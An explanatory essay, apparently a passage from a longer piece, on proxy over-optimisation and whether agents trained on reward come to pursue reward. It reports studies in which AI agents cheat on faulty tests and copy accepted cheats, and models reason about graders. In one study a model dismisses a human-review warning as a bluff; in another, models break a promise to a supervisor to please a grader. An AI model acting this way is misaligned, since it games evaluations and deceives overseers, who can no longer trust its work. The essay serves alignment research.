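$$I\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $I$ is the information in bits, and $q$ is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. $p$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attainable outcome. When $p$ is small, more information is required, because the proxy must identify good alternatives for all the situations in which its highest-ranked outcome is unattainable.

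The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy, and that the true reward depends only on outcomes. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution and are independent of what the agent can attain. Learning that one outcome is good therefore gives no information about the others.

How much information this requires depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. If $v=0.5$, $q=0.01$ and $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is large but feasible. Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

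They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups with equal rewards, so that the agent can generalise within a group. Here $p$ is the chance of attaining *some* outcome in a group. They argue that $p$ needn't be much larger than before, since similar outcomes may be attainable in the same situations. But it could be much larger if a group contained ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent could then almost certainly attain one of them, and with the same $v$ and $q$ the bound would fall to about 2.3 bits. A broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" might be like this. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish that safe proxies are unattainable in practice.

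The second main result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. The agent maximises $\lambda$ times the proxy reward minus the divergence from a starting mixture of policies, so $\lambda$ is $1/w$. The mixture contains the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the true reward. According to the theorem, if some policies in the mixture can turn out better than others, then some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero beat this starting point, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain.

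The proof uses a proxy made up of the true reward, scaled down, plus random noise that mostly hides it. It shows that expected true reward rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero. Even a faint signal shifts some probability towards better policies. This isn't true of every proxy, since any optimisation of the negative of the true reward would lower expected true reward.

The proof also doesn't establish an upper limit on the useful range. As $\lambda$ grows, the agent still chooses only among the policies in the starting mixture, which may not include the dangerous ones. The two theorems can be combined if all policies look equally good at the start, which is the case Marklund and colleagues mainly have in mind. If the noisy proxy also contains less information than the first theorem requires, true reward rises at first and eventually falls below the threshold. There is then a useful middle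 range, but the theorems don't establish how wide it is or how much the agent gains within it.

All of this assumes the proxy stays fixed. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training would delay the fall, if its errors follow the same curve each time. Marklund and colleagues also recommend continual learning of people's preferences. They add that their model also differs from current practice because an AI system that stops learning before release isn't explicitly maximising any reward when people use it, though it may still behave as if it were.

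## Whether an agent trained on reward pursues reward

Calling a trained AI system a reward maximiser can mean any of three things:

- *Training.* Training favoured policies that got high reward.
- *Result.* The trained policy gets high reward.
- *Aim.* The trained policy chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward.

A policy that fits all three descriptions can behave exactly like one that fits only the first two throughout training. The difference between these claims matters even if the reward is exactly what people want, whereas over-optimised proxies cause trouble because the reward is wrong.

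Suppose an agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid. One square is the exit, which is red throughout training. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing there and 0 for finishing anywhere else. After enough training it reaches the exit every time, so the training and result claims are both true. Then someone paints the exit blue and puts a red ball on another square. The agent walks to the ball, stops there and gets a reward of 0. The training claim is still true, because it concerns the past, but the result claim is false in the new grid.

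This suggests that the agent was never after reward, but doesn't prove it. An agent that wanted reward might go to the ball because it wrongly believes that red squares give reward. To find out, we have to change what the agent believes about reward. Suppose it reads on a sign that only the top left corner now gives reward. An agent that aims at reward goes to the corner, while one that aims at red squares or at exits ignores the sign. In the original grid all three would get full reward, so the result claim can hold without the aim claim. The aim claim can also hold without the result claim, for example if the sign is wrong.

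### How reward changes a policy

In a common family of learning methods called policy gradients, the policy usually doesn't see the reward for an action when it chooses that action. The learning algorithm uses the return afterwards to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,G\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $G$ is the return and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took.

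Suppose the agent goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-h})$, and $h$ starts at 0, so left and right are equally likely. The agent goes right, reaches the exit and gets a return of 1. With $\eta=1$, the formula raises $h$ by 0.5, and the chance of going right next time rises to 62%. If the return had been 0, $h$ would have stayed at 0.

The return only determines how much to strengthen whatever in the policy produced the action. If the agent went right because part of its network responds to red, the update strengthens that response. The formula does not give the policy a concept of reward or a desire for it.

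The usual comparison is between an agent trained on reward and people shaped by evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people try to leave as many as possible. They want food, sex, friends and children, which went along with having descendants in the past. In 2019, Evan Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik and others developed this idea into an account of learned optimisers, in which training is one optimiser and the policy it produces may be another, with a different objective.

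People disagree about how far the argument goes. The web forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts two positions. Alex Turner argues that reward becomes a trained agent's goal only under conditions too narrow to cover powerful future systems. The writer Gwern replied that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Gwern's position is clearly right about some planners. AIXI chooses its actions by predicted reward, as a commenter on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out. A planner in the grid with a correct map and the reward function would walk to the blue exit. But these systems pursue reward because someone designed them to. The question is harder for a policy that has no component built to pursue reward and was only shaped by reward during training.

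### What stronger selection favours

Sufficiently strong training might find policies that pursue reward, because those policies get the most of it. Whether it does depends on how often, during training, the actions that earn the most reward differ from those that best serve the other possible goals.

Suppose one policy goes to red squares, another to exits, and a third to wherever it expects reward. If the exit isn't red in 1% of the training grids, the red-seeker averages a reward of 0.99 and the other two average 1. With a KL penalty of weight $w$, as in the previous section, the best mixture weights each policy by its starting probability times $e^{r/w}$, where $r$ is its average reward. The gap of 0.01 therefore multiplies the odds against the red-seeker by 2.7 at $w=0.01$ and by about 22,000 at $w=0.001$.

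However, when the grading is correct, the exit-seeker and the reward-seeker get the same reward, so no amount of selection can separate them. But if faulty grading means that only a corner square is rewarded in 1% of the grids, and the reward-seeker can tell when this happens, it gains the same factor of 22,000 over the exit-seeker. Strong selection therefore favours reward-seeking most where the reward differs from what the designer intended.

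Training on varied tasks may also favour reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that tracking what a grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) rewards works well in many environments, so more reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to discover this strategy. A policy that seeks high scores from the grader can keep that goal when the task is writing code, whereas one that seeks red squares would need a new goal.

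Whether an agent trained on reward comes to pursue it also depends on the behaviours the agent starts with. A grid agent that learns from scratch knows nothing about reward, so it may have no reward-directed behaviour for training to strengthen. A language model, however, has read about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, which weakens the argument that an agent will have acquired other goals before it can think about reward.

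Researchers also select for reward, because they keep the training methods that produce high reward. In the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target*, one participant thought this selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. That seems plausible, because a researcher who compares scores can't distinguish an agent that seeks the exit from one that seeks reward either.

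An agent that already wants to reach exits has a reason not to become a reward-seeker, since it would then reach fewer exits if something else earned more reward. But it might still pursue reward as a means, for example to stop training from changing its goal. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, as opposed to terminal reward-seeking, in which the agent pursues reward for its own sake. Both fit the aim claim as long as the agent expects reward to be useful.

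### Selection and control

Training can try a policy, score it and change it, whereas an agent in the grid cannot retry a move. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) treats this as a difference between two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can generate any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output counts. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and each adjustment affects both the result and the remaining options.

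The difference between selection and control affects how we measure optimisation power. For a selection process, we can compare the final choice with a random choice from the same set of options. For a controller, the alternatives are paths it never took, so we have to decide what would have happened otherwise. The controller may also lack an explicit statement of its goal.

Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimiser" for systems that search internally for options that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. This sensibly excludes bottle caps, but Demski objects that it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated results without any apparent search or explicit target. He doesn't claim to have a precise alternative. The distinction is looser than it first appears, since evolution is a selection process but produces organisms that have to survive throughout the process, not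 only at the end.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. The search can only be as good as the program's model. Suppose a grid agent finds the best of 64 routes on its map. It scores 6 bits as a selector, but if the map omits a wall that blocks the route, the agent may achieve nothing as a controller.

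Another grid agent might store a move for each square and never search. It would behave like the searching agent until someone added a wall to both the grid and the map. The searcher would then find another route, while the stored moves would lead into the wall. But knowing that an agent searches doesn't tell us whether it is looking for red squares, exits or reward.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), a LessWrong post about language models, makes a related distinction between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex persists when new evidence shows that it no longer helps. For example, a model may keep using a stock phrase that graders liked in training after the user has asked it to stop. A model that pursues reward flexibly changes its methods as the evidence changes. Both behaviours may result from training on reward, but only flexible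 pursuit supports the aim claim.

### From misplaced coins to faulty tests

In early experiments on *goal misgeneralisation*, agents kept their abilities in new situations but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues reported one case in 2022. Their agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead, as Højmark and colleagues recount. The training and result claims both held while the coin was at the right-hand end, but running right no longer guaranteed the reward once the coin could be elsewhere. This is good evidence that a policy can succeed in training without aiming at the coin or the reward.

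*Reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, looks more like pursuit of reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions were not to write code that singled out test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer the test expected.

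Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record and instructions that omitted it.

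Cheating then spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. The cheating also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

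The experiments are relevant to the result claim because they show how much a model's score can depend on what it has just read. The same model rarely passed the faulty test on its own but nearly always passed it after seeing an accepted cheat. The experiments don't test the training claim, because the model's weights didn't change.

The evidence about the agents' aims is mixed. If agents wanted acceptance, that would explain why a sentence about how to get it had such a large effect. But many agents copied cheats that had failed to win acceptance. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

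Vaid suggests two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to break the rule, and the cheat itself gives them a working method. The second would explain why they also copy rejected cheats. Neither explanation requires an agent to want reward, so we can't infer from cheating alone that agents aim at reward.

### Do language models reason about reward?

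Some models write about graders while they work. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines versions of o3 from part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model filling in a safety log might reason about how the exercise will be scored.

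This kind of reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both ability and alignment. In one test, where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, such reasoning increased even though the total amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

A model can reason about reward without pursuing it, though. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its attitude to power, it considered more and more ideas about what might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that the written reasoning often doesn't explain the action that follows.

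Later training reduced metagaming in some tests but increased it in another. Between the late version and the released o3, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in the log test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test where doing well would block the model's deployment. The large fall in the log test might mean that o3 had acquired better motives, or only that it no longer wrote this reasoning down.

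*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests the choice more directly. It tells the model which number to output, but also hints that a grader rewards an odd number instead. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3, even when decoding the hint required working through a program in an obscure programming language.

A hint in a prompt may look like part of the puzzle, so following it doesn't necessarily show disobedience. But the late version sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers specified that doing so would be misaligned. It also sometimes did so after they warned that people would review its reasoning, and in some of these cases it concluded that the warning was a bluff. This supports the aim claim for some prompts, though the model's motives are hard to infer because it concluded that it was in a test.

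### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs through further training instead of through the prompt. Their method is similar to the sign in the grid. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leaders prefer another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe what AI models do, so the copies have no example to imitate.

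Both preferences have to change together. If a model learned only that the grader liked a certain style, it might adopt that style because it assumed that users liked it too. Making the two conflict removes that explanation. If $R_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ is the rate when the other party does, the measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

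A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, they trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied the measure to four versions of o3 from different points in the same reinforcement learning run. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

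| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case the documents described the company's leaders as preferring the opposite. The late version therefore mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whether or not that was honest. In some runs it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning.

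When Højmark and colleagues averaged over 14 tests, the preference for the grader on neutral matters of coding style also grew during training. Preferences between users, leaders and European law changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have strengthened the other preferences too.

Further evidence came from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks whose tests the models could tamper with. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. We would expect this pattern if faulty grading favours reward-seeking over doing the task.

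These results are the best evidence here for the aim claim, because the models' behaviour changed with their beliefs about the grader. However, the o3 results come from one training run, before safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was weaker or uncertain in some tests, and training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

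Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, even when its output doesn't mention the grader. When researchers suppressed that representation by altering the model's activity, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping the model to get reward.

### Reward-seeking that depends on the situation

None of this implies that models pursue reward everywhere. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* discusses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate that the evaluator METR had detected in any public model on its standard test setup. The post argues that the model would be nearly useless if it treated every request the way it treated those tests. But its author used the model almost daily to design and write software and didn't see it cheat.

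One of Højmark's co-authors replied to the author that models often cheat in everyday coding, and that one person's experience deserves less weight than the experiments. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the author accepts that models in some settings adapt to what they think a grader wants, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property that a model has in a particular range of situations.

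Another commenter offered an explanation that fits both observations. A model that aims at reward may do best by exploiting a simple grader when it can guess how the grader works, and by doing what the user wants when the request is realistic and the grading criteria are broad. The same aim could then produce cheating on a benchmark and good work in an office, so good behaviour in the office would be weak evidence against the claim that the model aims at reward.

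### Strong optimisation with a low return

If an agent may have a goal other than its training reward, we can't tell from its return how strongly it optimises. The agent that walks to the red ball gets no reward, so by return it is worse than an agent that finishes on a random square, which gets 1/16 on average.

Measured against the goal of reaching the ball, the agent scores 4 bits, the maximum, if the baseline is equally likely to finish on any of the 16 squares. The same agent scores 0 bits on the designer's ordering, which ranks the exit first and all other squares equal last. The baseline has about a one in a million chance of reaching the ball on five grids in a row, with the ball in a new random place each time.

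Similarly, in the three-outcome example, an agent that always brings about the outcome worth 0 has the lowest possible return. If its own ordering ranks that outcome first, it scores 1.585 bits on that ordering. An agent that always brings about the outcome worth 4 gets the same score on the original ordering.

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. If the reward were for passing the visible tests, Claude would have earned nothing, while a model that cheated would have earned nearly full marks. Claude followed its instructions every time, and Vaid doubts that cheating was too hard for it.

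A low return is therefore evidence of weak optimisation only if we have other reasons to think the agent was pursuing that reward. Measures of goal-directedness can provide such reasons, but only when the possible goals lead to different actions. On the original grid, the exit is always red, so we could not tell whether the agent was pursuing the exit, the colour or the reward, however long we watched it.
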